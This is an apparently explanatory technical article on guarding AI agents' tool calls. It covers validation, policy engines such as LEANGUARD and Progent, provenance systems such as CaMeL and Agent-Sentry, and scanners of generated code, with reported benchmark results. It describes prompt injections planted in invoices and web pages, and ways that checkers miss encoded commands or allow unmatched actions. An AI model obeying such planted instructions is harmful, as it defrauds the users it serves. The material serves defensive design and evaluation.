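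One detector identifies the conditions a tool call depends on, such as the existence of a file, and checks them without changing anything. On 2,508 labelled calls, 94% of its warnings were correct, and its combined accuracy score implies that it caught about 72% of the invalid calls. It took a median of 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 17.73 seconds for the best model used as a judge. In a controlled test, agents that received its warnings corrected 95% of their invalid calls.

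The detector lets a call through when a check is inconclusive. That is reasonable for a programming agent looking for a file, because a wrong guess usually produces only an error message. A refund tool should *fail closed*, meaning it stops the action when a check can't run. If the order database were unavailable, the tool would issue no refunds until the database recovered.

### Keeping values separate from commands

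A value that has passed these checks can still cause trouble if the harness pastes it into a command. Suppose the shop's staff can ask the agent to find orders by surname:

```python
# The surname becomes part of the command
db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = '{surname}'")

# The surname travels separately
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?", [surname])
```

The first version fails for a customer named O'Brien. SQL, the language of the command, uses an apostrophe to mark the end of a piece of text, so the database reads "Brien" as part of the command. SQL injection exploits the same flaw. The second version handles O'Brien correctly because it is a parameterized query, which OWASP recommends for every database operation that involves model output.

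Parameterized queries have limits. Databases generally don't accept table or column names as parameters, so if the model chooses which column to sort by, the harness needs an allow-list of columns. A parameterized query with the wrong order number still returns the wrong order. If the model writes the whole query, the query itself is untrusted and needs the checks that apply to generated code.

The same separation is needed when the harness starts another program. If the harness builds one line of text and passes it to the *shell*, the software that interprets typed commands, the shell may run part of a value as a second command. Passing the program's name and each value as separate items avoids the shell. The program might still treat a value that begins with a hyphen as an option, but the five-digit rule prevents this for order numbers.

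Text that people will read also needs encoding, which OWASP advises matching to the place where the text will appear. If the shop's staff view the refund's `reason` in a browser, the application should encode it so that the browser shows any code in it as plain text. Email templates need a similar step.

### File paths, web addresses and recipients

Some parameters determine where data comes from or goes, and a wrong value in one of them can expose information even if the rest of the call is correct.

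**File paths.** The harness should resolve the path to its real location, following any shortcuts to other folders, and then confirm that the location is inside the permitted folder. A simpler option is for the model not to handle paths at all. For example, if the agent needs a returns form, it can supply an order number and the harness can find the file.

**Web addresses.** A tool that fetches web pages runs inside the shop's network and may be able to reach systems that outsiders can't. In *server-side request forgery*, an outsider induces a server to send requests to those systems. OWASP lists this attack among the possible results of poor output handling. The harness should split the address into its parts and compare the host name, which identifies the site, with an allow-list. Searching the whole address for a trusted name is not enough, because the name can appear in a part that doesn't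 determine the destination. A permitted site may also redirect the request, so the harness should check each new address the same way.

**Recipients.** *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests that an email tool distinguish internal from external recipients, and approved from inferred ones. The address in a customer's account is approved, but one the model found in a return note is inferred, and a stranger may have put it there. The paper also separates drafting a message from sending it, so an agent could draft an email to an inferred address without being able to send it. `issue_refund` avoids the problem because it has no recipient parameter, and the payment service refunds the card that paid for the order.

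### GuardianAgentBench

A refusal stops a wrong payment, but the customer with the grinder is still owed $80. The harness can return the reason for the refusal to the model and let it correct the call. Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Guardian Agent Bench*, using a benchmark of 580 scenarios in six areas, including customer service, email and finance. In 182 of the scenarios, the simulated tools return problematic output, such as errors, incomplete data or planted instructions. Without guardrails, the best of six models averaged only 74.8% correct.

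The researchers sorted the failures into five types. The shares below cover all six models on three software frameworks:

| Failure | Example | Share of a model's failures |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a required call | Creating a calendar event without checking for conflicts | 35.5–57.2% |
| Repeating a call | Calling the same unsuitable tool again and expecting a new result | 20.2–32.2% |
| Choosing the wrong tool | Looking for free slots when the task was to find conflicts | 12.5–25.3% |
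| Invalid or missing parameters | Writing a date with slashes when the tool expects hyphens | 4.5–16.6% |
| Calling tools in the wrong order | Cancelling an order before checking that it is eligible | 0.6–4.4% |

Parameter errors are a small share of all errors, and a parameter check cannot examine a call the agent never makes. Naik and colleagues therefore built three guardrails that run before each proposed call. *Argument validation* compares the call with the schema and the context, for example by confirming it includes a user ID. The *tool coverage check* looks for required steps the agent has skipped, and the *relevance and cost check* looks for redundant or irrelevant calls.

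The guardrails return one of three results. A *pass* lets the call run. *Corrective feedback* gives the agent a message such as "Missing required parameter user_id", and the agent revises its plan and tries again. If the fault remains after two retries, a *block* stops the call permanently and alerts a person.

Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 of 580 scenarios without the guardrails. With them, it passed 30 of those 151 but failed two that it had previously passed, a net gain of about 4.8 percentage points. Some of the failed scenarios would probably have passed on a second run anyway, but chance seems unlikely to explain most of the gain, since only two scenarios changed in the other direction. The guardrails raised the six models' pass rates by 2.8 to 7.7 points. Adding safety instructions to the prompt raised the pass rate of one weaker model, DeepSeek-V3.2, by 5.5 points but made almost no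 difference to Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini-3-Pro or GPT-5.2 Pro.

All three guardrails that Naik and colleagues call rule-based ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results are better evidence for a *model reviewer*, a second model that judges a proposed action, than for fixed rules like the shop's comparison with the order record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also generated the scenarios and graded the answers, which could favour guardrails that share its judgment, although its grades matched human annotators' grades in 56 of 60 sampled cases.

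## Rules that decide whether an action is permitted

A refund call can pass every check on its values and still be one the shop doesn't allow. Suppose the harness receives the correct call for the cracked kettle, £24 on order 48213, in five different situations:

| Situation | Should the shop pay? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer who placed the order asks a week after delivery | Yes | Nothing stands in the way |
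| Somebody logged in to a different account asks | No | Who is asking |
| The shop already refunded the kettle yesterday | No | Earlier actions |
| The shop is investigating the account for fraud | No | The state of the account |
| The 30-day return period is over, but a manager has approved this refund | Yes | Prior authorisation |

Comparing the call with the order record catches the request from a different account, but not the second refund for the same kettle, because £162 of the £186 payment has not been refunded.

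A *policy engine* is software that applies written rules to decide whether an action may go ahead. It runs outside the model, so a persuasive message to the agent doesn't change the rules.

### How a policy engine reaches a decision

Before the tool runs, the harness collects the facts needed to apply the rules. For a refund, these include the logged-in customer, the order's owner and delivery date, earlier refunds, the account's status and any approval from a manager. These facts have to come from systems the model can't alter, so a customer's claim that a manager has agreed doesn't count as approval.

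The engine then tests the call and the facts against the rules. In readable pseudocode, the shop's refund rule could be:

```
PERMIT issue_refund
    when the support agent calls it for a logged-in customer

REQUIRE for issue_refund
    the order belongs to that customer
    the amount is no more than what remains of the payment
    a manager has approved this exact refund, OR all of these hold:
        the order arrived in the last 30 days
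        the order has had no earlier refund
        the amount is £50 or less

FORBID issue_refund
    when the account is under a fraud investigation

OTHERWISE refuse
```

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses these three kinds of rule. A call goes ahead only if at least one permit applies, every requirement holds and no forbid applies, so a broad permit can't override a fraud investigation. The mistaken £186 refund would need a manager's approval. But the rule doesn't compare the amount with the kettle's price, and a mistaken refund of £42 would still go out.

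Developers usually write such rules in an existing language. Two common choices are Cedar, developed by Amazon, and Rego, used by the open-source policy engine Open Policy Agent. Both keep the rules separate from the application's code, so the shop can review or change its refund policy without changing the agent's code.

The last line of the pseudocode makes refusal the default. If a developer gives the agent a new tool for changing delivery addresses and forgets to write a rule for it, the agent can't use the tool, and somebody will soon notice and fix that. If the default were permission, the agent could change any customer's address, and the shop might not find out until parcels went missing.

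The engine also has to block the call when a fact is missing. This is easy to get wrong when a condition requires something to be absent, such as a fraud investigation. If the fraud system is down, a carelessly written rule would treat the missing answer as no investigation and let the refund go out. LEANGUARD distinguishes a condition it couldn't evaluate from one that is false, and it allows a call only if every relevant condition was evaluated without an error.

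The engine returns its decision, usually with the rules that failed, and the harness either runs the tool or tells the agent why it didn't. Explanations helped a little in Sankar and colleagues' tests. Agents told only that a call had not run later met the missing requirement and completed the action in 5.5% of cases, compared with 9.1% when they also received the failed rule and a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation.

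LEANGUARD also reserves each action before the tool runs, and it keeps the reservation if the outcome is unknown. If the payment service timed out during the kettle refund, the agent couldn't simply send another £24.

### Progent's rules for a single task

The shop can write its refund rule once because the rule is the same for every customer. A personal assistant is harder to write rules for, because sending an email may be what the user wants in one request and a data leak in the next. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing policy languages, including Cedar, don't suit agents whose permissions should change from request to request.

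Each Progent rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its parameters. For example, a rule might allow the agent to send a Slack message only if the recipient is Alice. Progent applies forbid rules before allow rules and blocks any call that matches neither. It can then stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error so the agent can try something else.

In Progent, a language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes. A *solver*, a program that settles questions of logic, then checks whether the new rules allow anything the old ones blocked. If they don't, Progent applies them automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval. Planted text may fool the model into proposing a wider permission, but it can't put that permission into effect by itself.

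Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions, using GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the rules. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. These figures assume a careless user who approves every expansion. When a person reviewed the rules and expansions, no attack succeeded. The initial rules alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules the model wrote before it saw any outside text.

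On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those the task needed. Rules that people wrote with prior knowledge of the tools stopped them all.

Progent did much worse on longer tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks in shopping, software management and daily life, in which the agent discovers some of the steps only along the way. For example, a website may ask for a code that arrives by email. Depending on the model, agents completed 10% to 60% of the tasks with no defence, but only 3% to 25% with Progent. Li and colleagues found that Progent had trouble assigning the right permissions when there were many tools, and that the errors accumulated until it blocked nearly every useful tool.

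*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which are hard to write, and that its updates may loosen the rules when a tool returns planted instructions. The approval step addresses the second objection only if the approver sometimes refuses. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of updates needed approval, which gives a person some chance of reading them properly.

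### LEANGUARD and what its proof covers

LEANGUARD enforces fixed business rules, so it is closer to what the shop needs. Sankar and colleagues wrote the rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The rules can refer to history as well as the current state. For example, they can require the agent to look up an order before changing it, or to change each order only once.

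The main test used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in retail, airlines and telecoms. Each part of the benchmark comes with a written company policy. Sankar and colleagues turned the parts that software can enforce into 45 rules covering 43 tools. Five Qwen models, from very small to medium-sized, then attempted 278 tasks each under three conditions:

| Condition | Tasks completed, all models | Retail tasks completed |
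|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 72.7% | 73.9% |
| LEANGUARD, refusal only | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| LEANGUARD, refusal with explanation | 70.9% | 66.0% |

Without LEANGUARD, agents made at least 33 forbidden changes in 1,390 conversations. With it they made none, because it runs only the calls its rules allow. When agents received an explanation, the overall drop in completed tasks was small enough to be due to chance. But in retail, task completion fell by almost eight percentage points, which is the more relevant figure for a shop. This may be because the retail rule limiting changes to each order was stricter than the benchmark's policy.

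A second benchmark, DTap, tests both direct attacks by malicious users and indirect attacks through instructions planted in outside text. LEANGUARD reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the agents had permission only to read records, and their success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. They completed no legitimate tasks in travel, finance or law. Telecoms is a fairer test because its legitimate tasks rarely required changing anything. Agents there completed about 75% of those tasks with or without LEANGUARD, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

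The attacks that still succeeded involved no forbidden action. They caused harm through what the agent told the customer, such as a false bill amount, and a policy engine that inspects only tool calls doesn't inspect those replies.

The proof covers the software that evaluates the rules. It shows that, for every policy and every possible history, LEANGUARD allows a call only when the rules permit it under a separate mathematical definition of their meaning. The computer checks the proof once, when the developer builds the policy, so it adds no work to each call. Without such a proof, a shop might write a correct refund rule and still pay the wrong person because its software mishandled the condition "no earlier refund".

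The guarantee rests on several assumptions that the proof doesn't establish:

- The rules express what the business intended. Sankar and colleagues drafted theirs with a model and corrected them by hand.
- The software that collects the facts reports them accurately.
- Every tool call that matters goes through LEANGUARD.
- The record of a customer's consent matches what the customer agreed to.

The last assumption failed in some of the tests, where a model stood in for the confirmation screen. In one kind of error, the recorded approval left out the customer's limit on the payment, so LEANGUARD correctly applied its rules to an inaccurate record of the approval.

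Lean can also search for a permitted version of a refused call. Sankar and colleagues tried this afterwards on 252 refusals caused by a parameter's value and found a provably permitted alternative for 88, in a median of two milliseconds. Most of these alternatives sent a refund to the original payment method. The customer may not want the alternative, so it would make sense for the agent to ask first.

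### Tracking where a value came from

Some decisions depend on the source of a value rather than on the value itself. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example from AgentDojo. In some tasks, the user asks the agent to email a particular person. In others, the user asks for something else, and the instruction to email that person comes from planted text. A fixed list of permitted recipients must either allow both emails or block both.

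A record of sources can separate what influenced an agent's decision from what justified it. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term *execution provenance* for a structured record of an agent's run and the relations between its parts. They stress that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. For example, a line in an email may lead the agent to choose a recipient without making that choice legitimate.

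Suppose the shop's staff use an agent to pay suppliers. An employee asks it to pay the latest invoice from Northgate Kettles, and the invoice is a web page that an outsider might have altered. The shop can accept the total from the page if it matches the purchase order, but it should never accept the bank account number, because an outsider who changed it would receive the money.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, enforces this kind of distinction. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that it divides the work between two models. A *privileged model* reads the employee's request and writes a plan as a short program, without seeing the invoice. A *quarantined model* reads the invoice and extracts information from it, but has no tools. A simplified plan could be:

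```python
invoice = read_latest_invoice("Northgate Kettles")
total = quarantined_model("Find the total", invoice)
account = supplier_records("Northgate Kettles").account
pay_supplier(account, total)
```

An *interpreter*, ordinary software that runs the plan line by line, makes the tool calls. It tags each value with where the value came from and who may read it. Here `total` is tagged as coming from the outside web page, and `account` as coming from the shop's own records. Before each tool call, a rule checks the tool, its parameters and their tags, then allows or blocks the call. The shop's rule would block any payment whose account number didn't come from its supplier records.

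If someone has added "pay this other account instead" to the page, the privileged model never reads that sentence, so the plan stays the same. The quarantined model does read it and might return a wrong total. Separating the models doesn't prevent this, so CaMeL also needs the tags and rules. The tag for permitted readers instead limits who can receive data, for example by keeping private sales figures out of an email to a supplier.

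Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) state the guarantee more exactly in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. Outside data can influence which branch of a plan runs, but it can't add a new branch. They also found that this guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each uses CaMeL, because one agent may pass outside text to another as part of an instruction. They address this by sending instructions and outside values separately, much as a parameterized query does.

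Since the plan exists before any tool runs, software can also check it as a whole. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, tests every possible path through the plan against rules about the order and completion of actions. For example, a rule could require any plan that cancels a paid order to refund it too. A check on the cancellation alone can't enforce that, because the refund comes later. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns that path to the privileged model so it can repair the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

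### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times with each of two models. CaMeL completed 32 of the 48 runs with one model and 34 with the other when the rules on tagged values were turned off, and 18 with each model when they were on.

With the rules off, attacks succeeded in only five of 622 runs, so separating the two models had already stopped nearly all of them. Turning the rules on stopped the remaining five but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. The rules are still needed, because a capable attacker would more likely target the values in tool calls that the plan does contain. In about two thirds of the benchmark's combinations of task and attack, the attack instead needed a call that the plan would never contain.

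Much of the loss comes from requests that leave a sensitive decision to outside text. If the employee says "pay whatever account is on the invoice", the shop's rule blocks the payment the employee asked for. Garby and colleagues built an agent that can mark such a use of outside data as acceptable while it is planning, before it reads the data. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 36 of 48 runs. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both on a task in which the user asked the agent to pay as a file instructed and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Recording where data came from doesn't help detect that fraud, because the user chose the source.

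Other tests also found a large loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks on the full AgentDojo benchmark but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. It completed none of Li and colleagues' open-ended tasks, because a plan fixed at the start can't include steps that the agent discovers later. Most of these figures come from researchers who were presenting competing systems and had to adapt CaMeL to their own tests. Peters-Gill and colleagues, whose team includes one of CaMeL's designers, call the loss comparatively modest and expect it to shrink as models get better at planning.

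CaMeL's drawbacks may be acceptable for the supplier payments, because the steps hardly vary and the sensitive value is already in the shop's records. It would suit a general office assistant much less well.

### Agent-Sentry

Sequeira and Iqbal's system, Agent-Sentry, also tracks where values come from, but it needs neither a fixed plan nor hand-written policies. It learns from earlier runs what an agent normally does. For each parameter, it records whether the value came from the user's request, a trusted tool or an untrusted one. A classifier compares the pattern of sources with earlier runs and allows the call, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous. For ambiguous calls, Agent-Sentry checks whether sensitive values, such as account numbers, appear in a list from earlier legitimate runs. If that doesn't settle the matter, a model reviews the call.

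Sequeira and Iqbal tested one version with a learned classifier and another with simpler pattern rules:

| Test | Learned classifier | Pattern rules |
|---|---|---|
| Their own benchmark, on runs held back from training | 96.4% of legitimate runs allowed, 96.8% of attacks blocked | 89.3% allowed, 95.3% blocked |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, after training on their own benchmark | 64.4% allowed, 90.9% blocked | 79.1% allowed, 95.0% blocked |

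The drop on unfamiliar tasks matters most for a business that wants to add features. For the shopping agent, the learned classifier allowed only five of 11 legitimate runs. Sequeira and Iqbal's headline result, 95.1% of legitimate runs allowed and 94.3% of attacks blocked, is less informative because they tested the pattern rules on the same runs they had used to fit them. However, Agent-Sentry was faster than CaMeL, taking about 4 seconds per run compared with 27.

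Two design choices weaken Agent-Sentry as a permission check. First, it relies on the agent to report where each value came from, and planted text may already have misled the agent. Agent-Sentry compares the report with the text of earlier tool results, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Second, the version with pattern rules allows by default any call that matches no pattern.

### Writing the rules and supplying the facts

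Written rules produce the same decision every time they are given the same call and the same facts. Sankar and colleagues replayed 7,720 recorded decisions through LEANGUARD and reproduced them all. Before changing its refund rule, the shop could likewise replay last month's calls through the new version and see which customers it would have refused.

People must still write the rules, and a small omission can block much legitimate work. In DTap's medical tasks, LEANGUARD blocked agents from registering patients. Most later steps depended on registration, so the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed fell from 45.9% to 0.3%. The rules also have to change with the business. If the shop extends its return period to 60 days for Christmas and nobody updates the engine, the agent will refuse refunds that the shop has promised on its website.

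Trustworthy facts are harder to maintain than rules because some of them aren't in any database. The engine can confirm that the customer owns order 48213, that it arrived last week and that she has uploaded a photograph, but not that the kettle was cracked when it arrived.

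## Checking generated code before it runs

The `run_report` tool takes a whole program as its only parameter. A policy engine can decide whether the support agent may use the tool, but it treats the program as just a string. The harness has to examine the program's structure to determine anything about what it would do.

### The syntax tree of a report

A customer asks how much she has spent on coffee this year, and the model writes this:

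```python
from decimal import Decimal
from shop_data import read_orders

total = Decimal("0")
for order in read_orders(year=2026):
    for item in order.items:
        if item.category == "coffee":
            total += item.price
print(total)
```

The shop wrote `read_orders` itself. The function returns only the logged-in customer's orders, because the harness takes her identity from the session.

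The harness first parses the script into a *syntax tree*, which shows how the parts of a program fit together. Python comes with a parser that does this without running anything. In outline, the tree looks like this:

```
Module
├─ ImportFrom   decimal: Decimal
├─ ImportFrom   shop_data: read_orders
├─ Assign       total = Call Decimal
├─ For          order in Call read_orders
│  └─ For       item in order.items
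│     └─ If     item.category == "coffee"
│        └─ AugAssign   total += item.price
└─ Call         print
```

The harness then compares each part of the tree with the shop's allow-lists:

| Part of the script | What the shop permits | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Imports | `Decimal` from `decimal`, `read_orders` from `shop_data` | Allow |
| Function calls | `Decimal`, `read_orders`, `print`, `sum`, `len` | Allow |
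| Fields of an order or item | `items`, `category`, `price` | Allow |
| Language constructs | Assignments, `if`, `for` | Allow |

If the model had imported `requests`, a library for sending and receiving web data, the harness would have rejected the script before running any of it.

Besides the import list, the shop needs a list of allowed functions, because Python programs can open files without importing anything. It should also list `read_orders` by name rather than allow everything in `shop_data`, in case a colleague later adds a function there that changes orders. The lists have to leave out the features that run text as code or look up a function from its name in a string, because either would let a program call something whose name never appears as a call in the tree.

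The earlier script that ran `orders.delete(where="total < 500")` fails this check because `delete` is not on any allowlist. The check would also reject a harmless script that deleted rows from a temporary copy, but that matters little for a reporting tool.

### STELP

In *STELP*, Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built around this kind of check at the bank Capital One. The developer chooses a safe subset of Python's grammar and lists the tools a program may call. STELP refuses any program whose syntax tree goes outside those limits. It runs approved programs one statement at a time, puts time limits on tool calls and sends those calls through a separate service.

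The safety test of STELP used 164 short programs from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, and 470 altered versions. A model inserted a fault into each altered version, such as an endless loop or an attempt to read a system file, and people reviewed the results. STELP blocked all 470 altered versions and allowed 98.1% of the safe programs. In a separate timing test, it added a median of 0.19 milliseconds, although one program took 520 milliseconds longer.

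It is harder to tell how many ordinary programs such a list would refuse. In another test, STELP produced the same output as standard Python on all 361 programs, but Shinde and colleagues had selected those programs because they fitted the configuration. The shop could find out by running last month's reports through its own lists and counting the refusals.

### Packages and secrets

A model sometimes imports a package that does not exist or calls a function that a real package does not have. Missing files, packages and functions caused most of the invalid tool calls in the StateMirror study. The harness can look up each import before running the script and report any missing names to the model.

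A package's presence on a public registry doesn't show that it is safe. Anyone can publish a package there, including under a name that models often invent or people often type by mistake. An approved list with a fixed version of each package avoids the need to judge unfamiliar names. The check has to happen before installation, because installing a package can run code. The simplest arrangement for `run_report` is to install the few packages it needs in advance and prevent scripts from adding more.

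Invented functions are harder to catch than invented packages. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) found that static tools could detect 70.5% of invented library features on one benchmark. The tools missed some features because values can change type as the program runs, and a tool can't check whether an object has a function without knowing the object's type.

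Text matching works fairly well for finding passwords and access keys, because many keys have a recognisable prefix and length. The harness can compare every string literal in the syntax tree with those patterns, and Bedrock's filter for code can do a similar job. This method misses passwords that are ordinary words. It may also flag a long order reference as a key, so a match is better treated as a reason to hold the script than as proof of a leak.

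### SQL written by the model

The shop's staff might ask which products customers have returned most often since the start of November. A model could answer with a query:

```sql
SELECT product, COUNT(*) AS returns
FROM order_returns
WHERE returned_on >= '2026-11-01'
GROUP BY product
```

The harness can parse SQL into a tree as well, using a parser for the shop's particular database. For this query, it would confirm four things:

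- There is exactly one statement.
- It is a `SELECT`, which reads data, and nothing nested inside it writes.
- The only table is `order_returns`, which is on the permitted list.
- The only function is `COUNT`, which is also on a list.

The last check matters because some databases have functions that change data or read files, and a `SELECT` can call them.

Searching the text for forbidden words is a poor way to check a query. A rule against the word "update" would refuse a harmless query that sorts by a column called `updated_at`. A rule that accepts anything beginning with `SELECT` doesn't check the rest of the text. In the syntax tree, a column name and a command are different kinds of node, so the harness can tell them apart.

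The parser may still interpret an unusual statement differently from the database, so the harness may approve something other than what will run. The query should therefore run under a database account that can only read, and only from the permitted tables. The database will then reject a write that the parser missed. Neither protection limits which rows the query returns. If customers could trigger such queries, the shop would need the database itself to restrict each customer to her own orders.

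The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises against running model-written SQL directly and suggests strict query builders where possible. With a query builder, the model chooses a table, columns and filters from fixed options, and ordinary code writes the SQL. This would probably handle the shop's most common questions, leaving free-form SQL for the rest.

### Shell commands

The harness can parse a shell command, check the program and its options against an allow-list, and run it under an account with few permissions. An allow-list that names only programs is risky because many ordinary programs have an option that overwrites a file or starts another program.

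Text matching is even weaker for shell commands than for SQL. The shell rewrites a command before running it, replacing variables with their values and removing quotation marks. Two commands can look quite different and do the same thing, so a rule that matches the original text may miss commands it was written to catch. Programming agents usually need a shell, but `run_report` does not, and the shop should not give it one.

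AgentTrust (Yang, 2026) is an open-source checker that examines each action an agent proposes, such as a shell command, file operation or web request, and then allows it, warns about it, blocks it or sends it for review. Before applying its 170 text-pattern rules, it rewrites a command into plainer equivalents, for example by replacing a variable with its value. It then uses the most severe verdict that any version receives. Yang found that turning off this rewriting raised the miss rate on the larger of two test sets from 6.4% to 15.7%.

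Yang considered a full parser but judged it too complex for now, because shell syntax has many special cases. Yang also worried that developers would be tempted to run commands nested inside other commands to see their output. AgentTrust therefore still misses some commands with several layers of encoding, and Yang plans to add a parser in a later version.

The two test sets contain 300 and 630 proposed actions. A miss is an action that AgentTrust should have blocked but allowed, with or without a warning. A false alarm is any verdict other than "allow" on an acceptable action, so it includes warnings that don't stop anything.

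| Checker | Misses, 300 set | False alarms, 300 set | Misses, 630 set | False alarms, 630 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of 50 forbidden patterns | 88.4% | 0.0% | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentTrust's rules | 5.4% | 2.3% | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge | 2.3% | 7.5% | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| AgentTrust's rules plus DeepSeek-V3 | 0.8% | 9.0% | 0.3% | 4.8% |

A short list of patterns that match well-known dangerous commands gives a developer little protection. AgentTrust's rules did far better and took about two milliseconds per action. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, missed fewer dangerous actions than the rules but took more than a second per action and raised more false alarms.

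AgentTrust would probably do worse on commands from another company. Yang wrote the rules and labelled the 300 scenarios alone, used those scenarios to develop the rules, and added more rules after seeing what AgentTrust missed on the set of 630. An early version with 22 rules gave the right verdict on only 44.3% of the smaller set, and the next version, with 46 more rules, reached 94.0%. These tests show that the rules can cover a known list of actions, but they are much weaker evidence of how AgentTrust handles actions nobody had thought of. When no rule matches, AgentTrust allows the action unless the developer changes that setting.

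AgentTrust also looks for dangerous sequences of actions, such as reading a secret, encoding it and sending it out. This feature did not affect the results because every test scenario was a single action.

### Vulnerable code and harmful code

Some generated code does harm as soon as it runs, such as a script that empties a database's orders table. Other code works correctly but contains a *vulnerability*, a flaw that someone can exploit later. For example, a search page that pastes the surname a user types into a database command may run for years before anyone abuses it.

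One-off scripts need different checks from website code. Scripts for `run_report` are discarded after one run, so an outsider has little chance to exploit a flaw in one unless the script processes text from customers. The shop mostly needs to know what the script will do when it runs. Vulnerabilities would matter much more if a programming agent were writing the shop's website.

Whether code is harmful also depends on its purpose. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) point out in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* that a script that encrypts somebody's home directory might be used to protect their files or to hold them to ransom. The code could be identical in both cases.

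Meta treats insecure coding practices and malicious code that enters through prompt injection as separate risks in LlamaFirewall, its open-source set of guardrails. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues introduced the guardrails in *LlamaFirewall* (2025), and Meta uses them in production. According to Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components*, a scanner called CodeShield handles insecure coding practices. Meta combines CodeShield with a prompt-attack detector and AlignmentCheck, a model reviewer, to guard against malicious code from prompt injection.

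### How CodeShield works

Meta's *CodeShield* describes a static analyser of the same name that works in two stages. The first looks for suspicious patterns and takes under 100 milliseconds. If it finds any, a more thorough analysis follows, which takes about 300 milliseconds on average. In Meta's own systems, about 90% of inputs need only the first stage, and their total delay is typically under 70 milliseconds. The rules cover more than 50 classes of weakness in eight programming languages.

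The scanner's second stage checks only what the faster first stage flags, so it can clear false alarms but can't find weaknesses that the first stage missed.

Two measures describe how well such a scanner works. *Precision* is the share of flagged programs that are insecure. *Recall* is the share of insecure programs that the scanner flags, and the miss rate is the rest. The figures usually given for CodeShield are 96% precision and 79% recall. For every 100 insecure programs, it would flag 79, miss 21, and wrongly flag about three secure ones.

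Those figures come from Bhatt and colleagues' test of the Insecure Code Detector, which PyPI's *CodeShield* describes as the library CodeShield uses. They hand-labelled 50 model-written pieces of code in each language and compared their labels with the detector's. They had built the test prompts from open-source code in which the detector had already found a weakness, so the test concentrated on weaknesses the detector has rules for. The detector's recall on other kinds is probably lower.

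Shinde and colleagues describe CodeShield's security coverage as limited. Many of the faults in their test of STELP were endless loops and similar problems. A scanner for insecure coding practices may not be meant to catch these, but they matter for a tool like `run_report`.

### Measurements from 2026

*Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analysers, counted 126 papers that measured running time but only 39 that measured recall.

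Two studies from 2026 tested common analysers on model-generated code. The analysers differ in how deeply they analyse code. Bandit builds a syntax tree of a Python program and runs checks on it. Semgrep matches patterns that follow the structure of the code. CodeQL stores the program in a database and traces how values move between functions, which is slower.

In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) had reviewers examine 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o. Each task could easily lead to one particular weakness, and the reviewers found that weakness in 39% of the programs. The static analyzer Semgrep missed nearly half of the insecure programs. It passed 60% of all the programs and the reviewers passed 61%, but they often passed different ones.

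Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, ran Semgrep and Bandit on working Python programs from three models. They used three benchmarks and judged security independently of the analysers, using security tests, real attacks on a running program, or a model judge they had checked against human reviewers.

| Programs tested | Analyser | Recall | Precision |
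|---|---|---|---|
| Firouzi and Ghafari's 1,080 programs | CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari's 1,080 programs | Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| SecEvalPlus, short tasks with security tests | Semgrep or Bandit | 4.2–5.6% | 75.0–83.3% |
| BaxBench, web applications by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Semgrep or Bandit | 32.4% | 38.6% |
| RiskyPy, tasks chosen because analysers flag the answers | Semgrep or Bandit | 80.0–93.8% | 47.6–61.2% |

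Recall ranged from about 4% to 94%, depending mostly on how the researchers chose the tasks. It was high only on RiskyPy, whose designers kept a task only if Bandit or Semgrep flagged a model's solution. CodeShield's 79% comes from a test with a similar bias, so it is not a reliable estimate of how much the scanner would miss on other tasks.

Precision can also mislead unless it is compared with the share of all working programs that are insecure. On SecEvalPlus, at least 75% of the flagged programs were insecure, but so were 62% to 87% of all working programs. On BaxBench, attackers could exploit 38.6% of the flagged applications written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and 41.0% of all its working applications, so a flag did not help developers identify the exploitable ones.

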